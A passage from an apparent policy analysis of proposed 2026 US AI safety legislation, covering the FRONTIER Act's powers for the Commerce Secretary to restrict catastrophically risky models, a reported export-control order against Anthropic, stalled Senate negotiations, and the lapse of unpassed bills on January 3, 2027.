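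The bill contains a form of capability trigger. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could restrict it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding. An auditor who found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. But the Secretary would have no duty to act, which is also a weakness of the spaceflight exception.

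Even so, a written procedure would be an improvement. According to American Action Forum, the White House used export control law earlier in 2026 to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models, Mythos and Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off everyone to avoid breaking the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to state its reasons for a restriction and the conditions for lifting it, and the company could challenge them at a hearing.

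The Senate's version is harder to judge because negotiators had published no text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29.

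The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors who want to try again will have to introduce new bills, which could include a review of the pre-emption.
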